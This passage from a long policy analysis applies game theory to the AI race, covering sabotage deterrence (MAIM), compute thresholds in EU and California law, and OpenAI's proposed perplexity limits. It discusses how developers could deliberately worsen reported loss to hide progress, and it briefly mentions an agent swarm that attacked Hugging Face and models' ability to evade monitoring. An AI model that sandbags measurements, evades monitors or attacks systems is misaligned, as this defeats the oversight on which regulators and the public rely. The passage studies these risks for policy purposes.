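If both sides make such a commitment, each gets 30. The decision whether to commit is itself a game of chicken, and a more dangerous one. Suppose the two sides decide at the same moment, and play the mixed equilibrium of the original game if neither commits. A side that commits then gets 66 instead of 44.4 if its rival does not commit, and 30 instead of 34 if its rival does. In the mixed equilibrium of this new game, both end up committed about 71% of the time, and each side expects only 35.6, compared with 44.4 if neither were able to commit.

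*"Prisoner's Dilemma" and "Chicken" Models in International Politics* (Snyder, 1971) uses the two games to distinguish two kinds of conflict between states. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would rather fight than give way alone, and fear of exploitation keeps them from cooperating. Snyder associated this game with the security dilemma, in which states that might prefer peace arm because they can't trust each other. In chicken, each side would rather give way than fight, so a crisis becomes a contest over whose threat is more believable.

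A crisis can also pit a player of chicken against a player of the prisoner's dilemma. Snyder and Diesing, whose *Conflict Among Nations* (1977) is an extended study of crises in terms of payoffs, named this mixed case "called bluff". If A thinks that a second racer adds a harm of only 10, its payoff from mutual racing is 40 and it races whatever B does. B still puts that harm at 20, so its best reply is to give way. A player of chicken therefore gains by pretending to be a player of the prisoner's dilemma, which is a reason to doubt any government that says it would race regardless.

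### Building regardless and leaving safety to others

The argument "We will build regardless, so you had better slow down" treats AI development as a game of chicken. It can work only if the listener would rather come second than run a close race. In 2024, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) objects that this approach relies on rivals to acquiesce.

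Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that rivals would give way. In *Against racing to AGI*, they argue that racing can persuade an opponent that it has to race too, and that no actor is certain to race whatever happens. Their preferred payoffs are 3 for mutual restraint, 3 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for restraining alone. With those payoffs, a commitment to race would lead the rival to race too, because it would get 1 by racing and 0 by restraining.

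Some experimental evidence supports this worry. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants became more likely to develop unsafely once a competitor had done so, which put safe developers at a disadvantage. But participants who developed unsafely put only themselves at risk, so they lacked the main reason to yield in chicken, which is the shared harm that a second racer adds.

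A less obvious argument from chicken is that rivals needn't look after safety because a careful developer will do so whatever they do. Suppose A estimates the harm from a second racer at 20 and B estimates it at 30. If each thinks the other is equally likely to race or hold back, A expects 48 from racing and 47 from holding back, so it races. B expects 43 from racing and 47 from holding back, so it holds back. A then gets 66, while B, which takes the danger more seriously, gets 34.

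In chicken, a developer that publishes a high estimate of risk shows its rival that it will give way. Developers therefore have a reason to hide their fears, or to avoid studying the danger at all. In an assurance game, publishing the same estimate reassures the rival.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar outcome between unequal states, which it calls "Subversion". The leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and will probably win anyway. The laggard keeps racing because it sees a small chance to overtake. Here too the careful side bears the burden of safety, but it does so because of its position in the race, without either side having to outbluff the other.

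### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state will try to stop a rival from building superintelligence. They propose a deterrence regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, a state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might begin with covert interference and escalate to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and then wider hostilities.

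Under MAIM, states threaten to act before the dangerous system exists, whereas under mutual assured destruction they threaten to retaliate after an attack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons.

The decision to build and the decision to attack a rival's project are separate games. Papenhausen makes this distinction for nuclear weapons in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*. If a bomb costs 1 to build and lets the only side that has one take 2 from the other, building is a prisoner's dilemma. Using the bomb is an assurance game if the victim can retaliate but a first strike would weaken the retaliation.

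Sabotage acts as a penalty in the game where states decide whether to build AI. Whether the threat of sabotage is credible depends on a second game, where states decide whether to attack. That decision depends in part on whether a state fears domination or conflict more.

Table 16. How a state might rank the outcomes (4 is best)

| What the state fears most | It dominates | Neither dominates | Conflict over sabotage | Its rival dominates |
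|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domination | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Conflict | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Suppose A is considering a project that B would see in time to stop. If B fears domination most, it will attack, so A does better not to start. Players in the prisoner's dilemma also rank domination as the worst outcome, which leads to a race when neither side can respond in time. Here the same ranking leads A to hold back, because B can act before A has won. The fear of defeat that the Lowy Institute article blames for the race would therefore also make a threat of sabotage believable.

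If conflict is the worst outcome for B, its threat to attack is a bluff, and A can go ahead once it knows this. If conflict is the worst outcome for both, the game of attacking is chicken. A would stop if it were sure that B would attack, and B would give way if it were sure that A would carry on. The game of attacking can be chicken even when the game of building is a prisoner's dilemma.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to fear domination most, because a rival with sole control of superintelligence would threaten their existence. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, are less sure. The 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, they point out, and China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. The United States could also harden its projects against attack,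 hide its progress and commit itself in advance to massive retaliation, which in Chicken means giving up its own option to back down. Wildeford and Delaney call this strategy risky but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear rules.

The payoffs in RAND's model, 100 for first place and 20 for second, can illustrate how reliable sabotage has to be to deter A. Suppose each side gets 60 if A holds back and neither dominates. If A goes ahead, B may find the project in time and stop it, which leaves each side with X. Otherwise A dominates and gets 100, while B gets 20. A is deterred if the probability that B stops the project is above 40/(100 − X), which is two-thirds when X is 40. A more destructive conflict lowers X, so less reliable sabotage is enough to deter A. But B prefers conflict to domination only if X is above 20, so sabotage that B would be willing to carry out has to succeed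 more than half the time to deter A.

### Red lines, detection and escalation

A red line is the point at which a rival would attack. Hendrycks and colleagues want to deter what they call an intelligence recursion, in which many AI systems do AI research without human help. Wildeford and Delaney object that progress towards it is gradual and marked by no event as unmistakable as a missile launch. A state can therefore advance in steps too small to justify an attack.

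MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, an essay by David Abecassis, adds that waiting for automated research leaves very little time to respond. He would draw the line earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. A line there is easier to monitor but means giving up some of the benefits of AI.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence. They also say that deterrence can work without a precise line. The United States has never specified which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem reluctant to test the limit. If verbal warnings fail, a limited early attack can show that a line has been crossed.

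Ambiguity is less useful when a country can't itself tell how close it is to the line. According to *Refining MAIM*, developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and a model's abilities can grow considerably after training. A foreign intelligence service would find those abilities even harder to judge.

Attempts to detect a rival's progress can fail in two ways, according to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). The United States might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud computing programme and attack needlessly. Or it might watch chips and data centres closely and miss a better algorithm. DeepSeek-R1, which its Chinese developer trained comparatively cheaply, surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Spies who check a rival's progress could also steal its methods.

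The same article describes how fear could lead to war. Each side thinks the other will attack if a breakthrough seems near, so each has a reason to attack first. This resembles the assurance game of nuclear first strikes rather than chicken, in which a side that expects an attack backs down. A public commitment to attack would make the situation more dangerous.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence. They propose inspections and agreed steps of escalation, which they expect to reduce the danger. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage would itself persuade states to allow inspections. *Refining MAIM* finds this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish what it can't yet see.

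Sabotage may also do too little damage. Developers can restart training from a saved copy, and even Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. Abecassis reports that in war games, American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects but only slowed them down. Researchers at RAND, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, argue that if the worst that can happen is the loss of the project, stopping voluntarily is about as bad as being attacked. In the illustration above, X would then be 60, and A would go ahead unless sabotage were certain to succeed.

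Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. Threats could steer a rival away from the riskiest methods, and a rival that hardened its data centres would have less to spend on research. These effects are real, but delaying a project is a more modest aim than deterring it. *Against racing to AGI* adds that deterrence can only be temporary, because better algorithms and chips will eventually make large data centres unnecessary. If projects also become resistant to cyberattack, missiles will be the only remaining means of sabotage.

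On escalation, Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics wrongly judge MAIM by the standards of nuclear retaliation, because sabotage doesn't have to survive a first strike and can deter even if nobody knows who did it. The second point answers the objection about attribution, but an attacker that expects to be found out may still fear retaliation. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects threats of preventive war in favour of mutual restraint, assurance and resilience.

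### When both sides carry out their threats

MAIM succeeds if nobody has to carry out an attack, but in the first model in Root's RAND paper, both countries attack. Economic growth would be highest if both cooperated, yet each country does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. The choice of whether to attack is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, and neither country can win by seeming more determined.

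Root then adds repeated play, the possibility of preemptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that could follow a breakthrough in AGI. Each makes competition worse. The argument that repeated play can sustain restraint in a prisoner's dilemma usually assumes that every round starts afresh. If a successful attack instead leaves a rival further behind in the next round, repetition also makes sabotage more valuable. Only the risks that accumulate over time favour cooperation.

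### Ways to give way

If a race is a game of chicken, a compute cap needs less enforcement than in the prisoner's dilemma. An expected penalty of 10 reduces T to 56 and P to 20, so restraint is each side's better choice whatever the other does. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, the same penalty only turned the game into an assurance game.

Making it less humiliating to yield also helps. Wildeford and Delaney warn that an American president who negotiated under a threat of sabotage might look weak. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles in return for a public American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to remove missiles from Turkey. If a face-saving arrangement raised the yielding side's payoff, S, from 34 to 40, the chance that both sides race in the mixed equilibrium would fall from 36% to 14%.

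Two rivals can also take turns racing alone, which gives each an average of 50, compared with 44.4 in the mixed equilibrium. Neither gains by breaking the pattern, because the side whose turn it is to hold back would get only 30 by racing. Developers might take turns with large training runs, but not with a run that could produce a decisive lead, since the side going second might never get its turn.

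A mediator can do slightly better. *Subjectivity and Correlation in Randomized Strategies* (Aumann, 1974) introduced the correlated equilibrium, in which players follow private recommendations because none gains by disobeying. For example, a mediator could draw one of three plans at random and tell each side only its own part.

Table 17. A mediator's plans for the chicken game

| Plan | Probability | A's payoff | B's payoff |
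|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 20% | 60 | 60 |
| Only A races | 40% | 66 | 34 |
| Only B races | 40% | 34 | 66 |

If the mediator tells A to race, A knows B will hold back, so it obeys. If the mediator tells A to hold back, A knows B has a one-third chance of holding back too. A then expects about 42.7 from obeying and 42 from racing, so it still obeys. Each side averages 52, and they never race at the same time. The mediator can raise the chance that both hold back to 25% at most. Above that, a side told to hold back would do better to race.

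The mediator has to keep each side's instructions secret from the other. If A learned that both sides had been told to restrain, it would race. Governments seem very unlikely to leave control of superintelligence to such a draw, but companies might accept one for the timing of large training runs.

Finally, rivals can limit the commitments that make it impossible to back down. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. A heavily protected project is a commitment to race, because its owner has less to fear from continuing. Laws that forced a project to continue, or systems that retaliated automatically, would also remove the option to back down. The limits have to apply before a crisis, when neither side has gained an advantage by committing first.

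## Safety standards and thresholds as coordination problems

A mediator in a game of chicken depends on secrecy, which would be counterproductive in a pure coordination game. If A and B only need to count operations in the same way, each wants to know what the other will do, and a public announcement of which method to use is enough to coordinate them.

Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, found that people can often make matching choices without an announcement. He asked 42 people to name heads or tails and try to match a partner they couldn't talk to, and 36 chose heads. He also asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York with no prior arrangement. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. The booth stands out, and each person expected the other to notice that, though many other places would be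 just as good for meeting. An option that stands out in this way is called a focal point. What stands out depends on what people have in common, and Schelling's respondents lived around New Haven, whose trains arrive at Grand Central.

A focal point in a pure coordination game needs no enforcement. If matching is worth 1 and a mismatch 0, A should use counting method X as soon as it thinks B is more than 50% likely to use it. An announcement therefore only has to raise each side's estimate above 50%. Once A expects B to follow the announcement, and B expects the same of A, neither has a reason to deviate.

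In *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law*, McAdams (2000) argued that law sometimes works this way. When a traffic light fails and a bystander steps into the junction to direct cars, drivers obey because each expects the others to obey and doesn't want a collision, even though the bystander can't fine anyone. A law has the same effect on a larger scale because everyone knows about it.

McAdams and Nadler (2005) tested the idea in *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, using a game of chicken in which a message pointed to one of the two equilibria. The message carried no penalty, but it made that outcome more common, even when participants could see that a random device had picked it. So a public answer can help where interests partly conflict, as long as there is some outcome that everyone wants to avoid. In a prisoner's dilemma, a side that expects the other to obey does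 better by disobeying, and McAdams accepts that law then needs sanctions.

### What an agreement on a standard settles

Suppose A and B agree to test their models for dangerous hacking skills before releasing them. They need a common format for the results, they have to decide whose tests to use, and each then has to do the work needed to pass. People call all of this "agreeing on a standard", but each part involves different incentives.

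Choosing a format for incident reports is close to a pure coordination problem. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, calls for common measurements and incident reporting protocols. A company would gain nothing by using a different form, because nobody could compare its reports with those of other companies. It might gain by leaving out an incident, whichever form it used.

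Choosing whose tests to use is a battle of the sexes, because both sides are better off with a common test but each prefers its own. Suppose A has built its safety work around test X and B around test Y. A working limit, such as a compute cap, is worth 60 to each side, but a side that has to switch tests loses 4. Without a common test, the limit fails and each side gets 50.

Table 18. Choosing between two yardsticks

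| | B uses X | B uses Y |
|---|---|---|
| A uses X | 60, 56 (equilibrium) | 50, 50 |
| A uses Y | 50, 50 | 56, 60 (equilibrium) |

Both sides do better using the same yardstick, whichever it is, than using different ones, but each has a reason to hold out for its own. In the mixed equilibrium, each side sticks to its own yardstick with a probability of 62.5%, so they match only 47% of the time. Each side's expected payoff is then 53.75, less than the 56 it would get if both used the other side's yardstick.

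Focal points still have some influence when players prefer different outcomes. When Schelling changed the coin question so that matching on heads paid one player $3 and the other $2, and matching on tails did the reverse, 16 of 22 people in the first role and 15 of 22 in the second still chose heads. But Schelling's questions were informal, and Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, found that even tiny differences between the players' payoffs could make participants much worse at matching on an obvious label.

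Power often determines which arrangement states settle on. Krasner (1991), in *Global Communications and National Power*, objected that scholars of regimes concentrated on how states escape outcomes that are bad for everyone. In communications, he argued, states more often disagreed about which of several acceptable arrangements to adopt. National telephone monopolies had long run international services jointly, under rules that suited them. After the United States opened its own market to competition, it wanted rules that would let private companies in. It could move other states towards such rules because they needed access to its network and customers.

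According to Krasner, a strong state can use its power in such a contest to decide who takes part, move first so that others have to adapt, or change the payoffs with threats and rewards. OpenAI's September post, which has a section headed "The United States should lead", raises the same question of who sets an international standard.

Once A and B have chosen a test, passing it may mean delaying a model or spending computing power on safety. In the running example with k = 16 and c = 10, each gets 60 if both meet the standard and 66 if it alone cuts corners. Agreeing on the test does not remove that extra 6. If the shared harm c were 25, cutting corners alone would yield only 51, and the two would be in an assurance game.

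We can tell these problems apart by whether anyone would gain by secretly departing from the standard once it was public. A party usually breaks a convention openly, as Stein observed, but a party that breaks a burdensome rule wants the others to keep following it, so it has reason to hide the breach.

Table 19. What a party would do once the others follow a standard

| What the standard settles | The party's best choice | Game | What the agreement needs |
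|---|---|---|---|
| A common format | Follow it | Pure coordination | A publicly known answer |
| Whose tests to use | Follow them, or depart openly in the hope that others will switch | Battle of the sexes | A bargain, a leader or compensation for the side that adapts |
| Who bears a cost | Depart secretly, if the gain exceeds the added harm | Prisoner's dilemma | Detection and penalties |

### Round numbers in law

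Compute thresholds in current law combine all of these problems. Under the European Union's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk unless its provider shows otherwise. The provider must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers for breaches since 2 August 2026.

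California's law on frontier models, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its threshold is 10²⁶ operations, counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training. Developers above the threshold have to report critical safety incidents, and those with annual revenue above $500 million also have to publish a safety framework. The 10²⁶ figure was already familiar from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

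The threshold of 10²⁵ operations is useful because it stands out, although nothing happens to a model at exactly that point. A limit of 3.7 × 10²⁵ would prompt people to ask why not 3.6 × 10²⁵, and each answer would favour some developer. Schelling similarly observed that enemies in the Second World War could settle on "no gas" without negotiating, but "some gas" would have raised the questions of how much, where and against whom. A round power of ten also lets a developer work out, before training starts, whether the extra duties will apply. Lawmakers elsewhere can copy the number without debating it again, as California did with the figure from the revoked order.

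As long as a compute threshold only gives regulators and companies a common way to sort models, no one gains by secretly departing from it. Once duties depend on the threshold, a developer whose model took 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations could avoid the European duties by reporting 9 × 10²⁴. California fines a company at most $1 million for a single violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, while the European fine can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Inspectors would also have to be able to measure training compute, which hidden facilities make difficult.

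A developer can also legally build a more capable model while staying below a threshold. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains how this became easier. When European lawmakers drafted the AI Act, pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, used 90 to 99% of training compute, and more pretraining compute reliably produced a more capable model. Developers can now also improve models substantially by training them on other models' outputs and by teaching them to reason after pretraining, but the rules often don't count the compute used for these methods. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that governments were writing laws that assumed pretraining would keep growing just as companies were turning to reasoning at the time of use, which requires computation that training totals don't include.

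In December 2026, Anthropic released figures on the computation used to train its models. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said that most of the Claude models it released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), many took considerably fewer, and the totals include reinforcement learning. A commenter there pointed out that the company's largest models may still have exceeded 10²⁶.

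According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, McCandlish concluded that a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs can miss capable models when used alone, and said the threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵. It expects the lower threshold to cover more of its own models than of most competitors' models, because it thinks it trains more efficiently. If that is right, Anthropic is arguing for the option that suits it less in a battle of the sexes, which makes its statement about the risk more believable.

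The size of the change is roughly consistent with the estimate in MIRI's draft treaty that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the compute needed to reach the capability a fixed threshold was set to catch falls by a factor of ten in about 25 months. For the 10²⁶ threshold, it would have fallen by a factor of about 19 between October 2023, when the figure first appeared in the executive order, and June 2026.

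A focal point works because everyone settles on the same obvious number. This also makes it hard to update, since everyone has to move at once to a new number that is just as obvious. The European Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold without a new act of parliament, and can also designate a model trained with less compute as a systemic risk because of its abilities or reach. California's Department of Technology can only send the legislature recommended changes each year, starting in 2027. The European design keeps the round number as a visible default and relies partly on other measures to judge risk.

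### A speed limit measured in perplexity

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Their *People must remain in control of the future* presents human control as the reason both for these limits and for continuing to build AI. They want the limits to evolve, and want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The education blogger Downes (2026), writing under the same title, dismissed this as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That goes too far, but a moving limit gives nobody an obvious place to stop unless everyone knows beforehand what will move it.

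Altman and Brockman referred to perplexity as a way to measure progress. Their chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made the case for it eight days earlier. A language model reads a text and gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then

loss = average of −ln p over all tokens

perplexity = e^loss

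A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2 and a loss of about 0.69. Loss is also called log-perplexity, and lower values mean better prediction.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict, so tracking prediction is the key to understanding progress. He expects further transformative abilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7. He wants developers to commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone.

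Perplexity has much of what a focal point needs. It is a single number, developers already calculate it, and it keeps falling after scores on ordinary tests have no room left to improve. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluator METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) use it to show an acceleration at OpenAI, whose log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year.

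### Whose perplexity?

Loss depends on the text being predicted, and OpenAI measured its 13 models on its own code. Another company can't calculate a comparable loss without the same text, so a loss limit of 0.7 would mean something different at each developer.

Perplexity also depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models each give a certain word a probability of one quarter. One treats the word as a single token and has a perplexity of 4. The other splits it into two tokens, gives each a probability of one half, and has a perplexity of 2, although it predicted the word no better. Davidmanheim points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. A limit on perplexity per token would therefore make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit. OpenAI employees answered that they had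 made no specific proposal and that adjusting for the difference in tokens was easy. One way is to divide the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens.

This part of the dispute is a battle of the sexes game in which each side gains little from getting its preferred version of the rule. Davidmanheim accepts that the rule could be adjusted but objects that a good-faith proposal wouldn't leave the other side to explain why fairness requires it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily build a shared set of texts for all frontier companies, which would remove most of the advantage of having proposed the measure.

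Each company has also put forward measures that it already collects about itself. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed measuring how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) called on Anthropic to publish its perplexity scores too and, if it disagreed with the measure, to explain why. Four days later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the scores and explained the company's disagreement. OpenAI had published its scores first, and the discussion was now about the measure it had chosen.

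Altman noted that the developers had already agreed, under a White House accord, to establish safety standards, and he thought perplexity could help. A government could end the contest in the way McAdams describes, without fining anyone, by naming one measure and one set of texts, but that would not make the measure hard to cheat.

### Kaplan's reply

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) praises Pachocki's article, publishes Anthropic's own loss curve and offers to work on shared measures. But he sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss. *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技, reports these drawbacks with figures.

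One problem is that loss measures pretraining and misses what a model gains afterwards from reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and receives feedback. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, but scores 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Don't Worry About the Vase draws a similar conclusion from OpenAI's data, which show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 would have allowed nearly all the progress between them.

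Kaplan also argues that developers can easily make a model's score worse. Changing how the model is trained may raise its loss without making it less capable, so a company could build a model more capable than the limit is meant to allow while keeping its score within the limit.

His remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce AI that departs from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and says there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic also points out that companies could use the waiting time to find better ways to train models.

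Some of these objections hold even if nobody cheats. If two honest developers kept to a limit on loss but improved their models through reinforcement learning, they would still be racing without breaking any rule. A standard that fails to measure what matters is therefore defective whichever game developers are playing. Pachocki largely concedes this. According to Larsen and colleagues, he lists four problems: comparison between companies, the distance between loss and tests that call for action, progress outside pretraining, and uncertainty about how low loss can go. He proposed using perplexity together with other measurements, and Kaplan would keep loss alongside measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

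Those four problems don't include deliberate gaming of the yardstick, and this omission shows that the two proposals assume different games. If all developers want to stay within the limit, the yardstick only has to give them the same reading, but if one would rather exceed it, the yardstick also has to be hard to falsify.

In the running example, suppose that disguising a forbidden model lowers a developer's payoff by g. With c = 10, a developer gains 6 − g by exceeding the limit while the other keeps to it, so the limit holds without penalties only if g is at least 6. If Kaplan is right, g is close to zero. With c = 25, exceeding the limit would leave a developer 9 worse off even if g were zero. Agreeing on a number is then enough, provided each developer is at least 64% confident that the other will keep to it. But a score that anyone can falsify doesn't help create that confidence, because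 a bold rival could report the same score as a careful one.

Under a limit on loss, a developer would want its model to score badly on the shared texts while remaining good at everything else. Most benchmarks have the opposite problem, because companies want to score well on them. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could still be very capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to a letter that occurs in the texts. Auditors would catch that trick at once, but a subtler version might be enough to hide some progress. At the pace of 2026, raising the reported loss by 0.02, the width of Pachocki's window, would hide about seven weeks of progress.

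People who know the measure well disagree about how serious this is. In the comments on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman wrote that it must be easy to raise perplexity while barely harming the abilities a company cares about. Davidmanheim replied that a company could trivially game the measure if it set out to sabotage its score on a given set of texts, but that most other plausible measures are even easier to game. Larsen and colleagues expect observers to notice flagrant cases. They support even a simple limit as a first standard for others to amend, if a reasonable third party judges compliance. Pachocki doesn't say in the post who would judge it.

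Such a judge needs far more access than a body that only publishes a common test. Larsen and colleagues would have auditors read the training algorithms and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities that the company had hidden. With the earlier penalty of 20 and gain of 6, auditors would have to detect disguised violations more than 30% of the time to deter them. The gain may also grow while the limit is in force, because companies can keep discovering better algorithms that they aren't yet allowed to use. If those discoveries raised k from 16 to 20, the gain from breaking the limit would rise from 6 to 10, and the auditors would have to succeed more than half the time.

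Some cases would remain unclear even with full access. A company might change how it divides text into tokens, or train its models to predict several tokens at once, and either change would worsen the models' perplexity for reasons unrelated to the limit. Larsen and colleagues doubt that anyone could always tell whether such a change counts as gaming. The developers would have to agree in advance on which changes are allowed, and each would want to protect its own training methods.

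## Pausing and pacing when each side can watch the other

OpenAI's proposed limits on perplexity are a kind of pacing, which means limiting how fast capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. A company that paces its work can speed up again when it sees a rival pull ahead, and its rival knows this. Most of the games discussed so far leave out such responses because each side chooses only once. In two economic models from 2026, rivals watch each other while the danger grows.

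### What the 2026 proposals ask for

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatories on the day it appeared (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and 1,386 by September. The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make a slowdown possible, but it doesn't call for a slowdown. The reason it gives is that companies and countries are under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. This implies only that P exceeds S, so the game could be either a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game.

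One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, comes closer to naming a game. He signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Players of an assurance game may need common knowledge, but it wouldn't stop a player of the prisoner's dilemma from racing.

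Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for an actual slowdown in September. He was worried that AI had begun to speed up the research that produces its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. He stresses that pacing doesn't mean halting training, and proposes three steps:

1. Every frontier company works with embedded evaluators, as Anthropic now does. Amodei wants governments to require this of the others.
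2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei's wording fits more than one game. He expects coordinated pacing to give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which suggests that a company would lose only by slowing down alone, as in an assurance game. But he also blames a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" and wants governments to compel the other companies, which fits a prisoner's dilemma better. His November essay outlines legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors. He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly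 because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first, which again implies only that P exceeds S.

Between the publication of the two essays, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Self-policing is enough in a harmony game, where each company would be careful anyway. It may also be enough in an assurance game if the companies already trust each other.

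Critics doubt the motives behind the call for pacing. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In a summary of his argument, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he adds that bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent for embedded evaluators, have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. Karpf therefore assumes a prisoner's dilemma, in which a company's interest in racing outlasts its good intentions. The blogger Rod Trent suspects that the leader would lose nothing by slowing down. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026), he writes that the word "frontier" in Amodei's proposal "functions like a moat". If he is right, Anthropic's support for pacing is weak evidence that it would give up anything for safety.

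### When stopping is final

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed that this would be better but said "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) open *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask why coordination should be hard if each company would stop provided the others did.

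In their model, two firms improve their technology at the same fixed speed until they stop, and a firm can't restart after stopping. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is still advancing, a disaster can permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, or the chance of disaster per unit of time, depends on how advanced the leader is. Once both firms have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning from their existing technology.

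In the simplest version, a firm's profit rises at a rate α with its own progress and falls at a rate β with its rival's. If the rival has already stopped, the firm gains α by continuing but risks the hazard λ, so it stops when λ reaches α.

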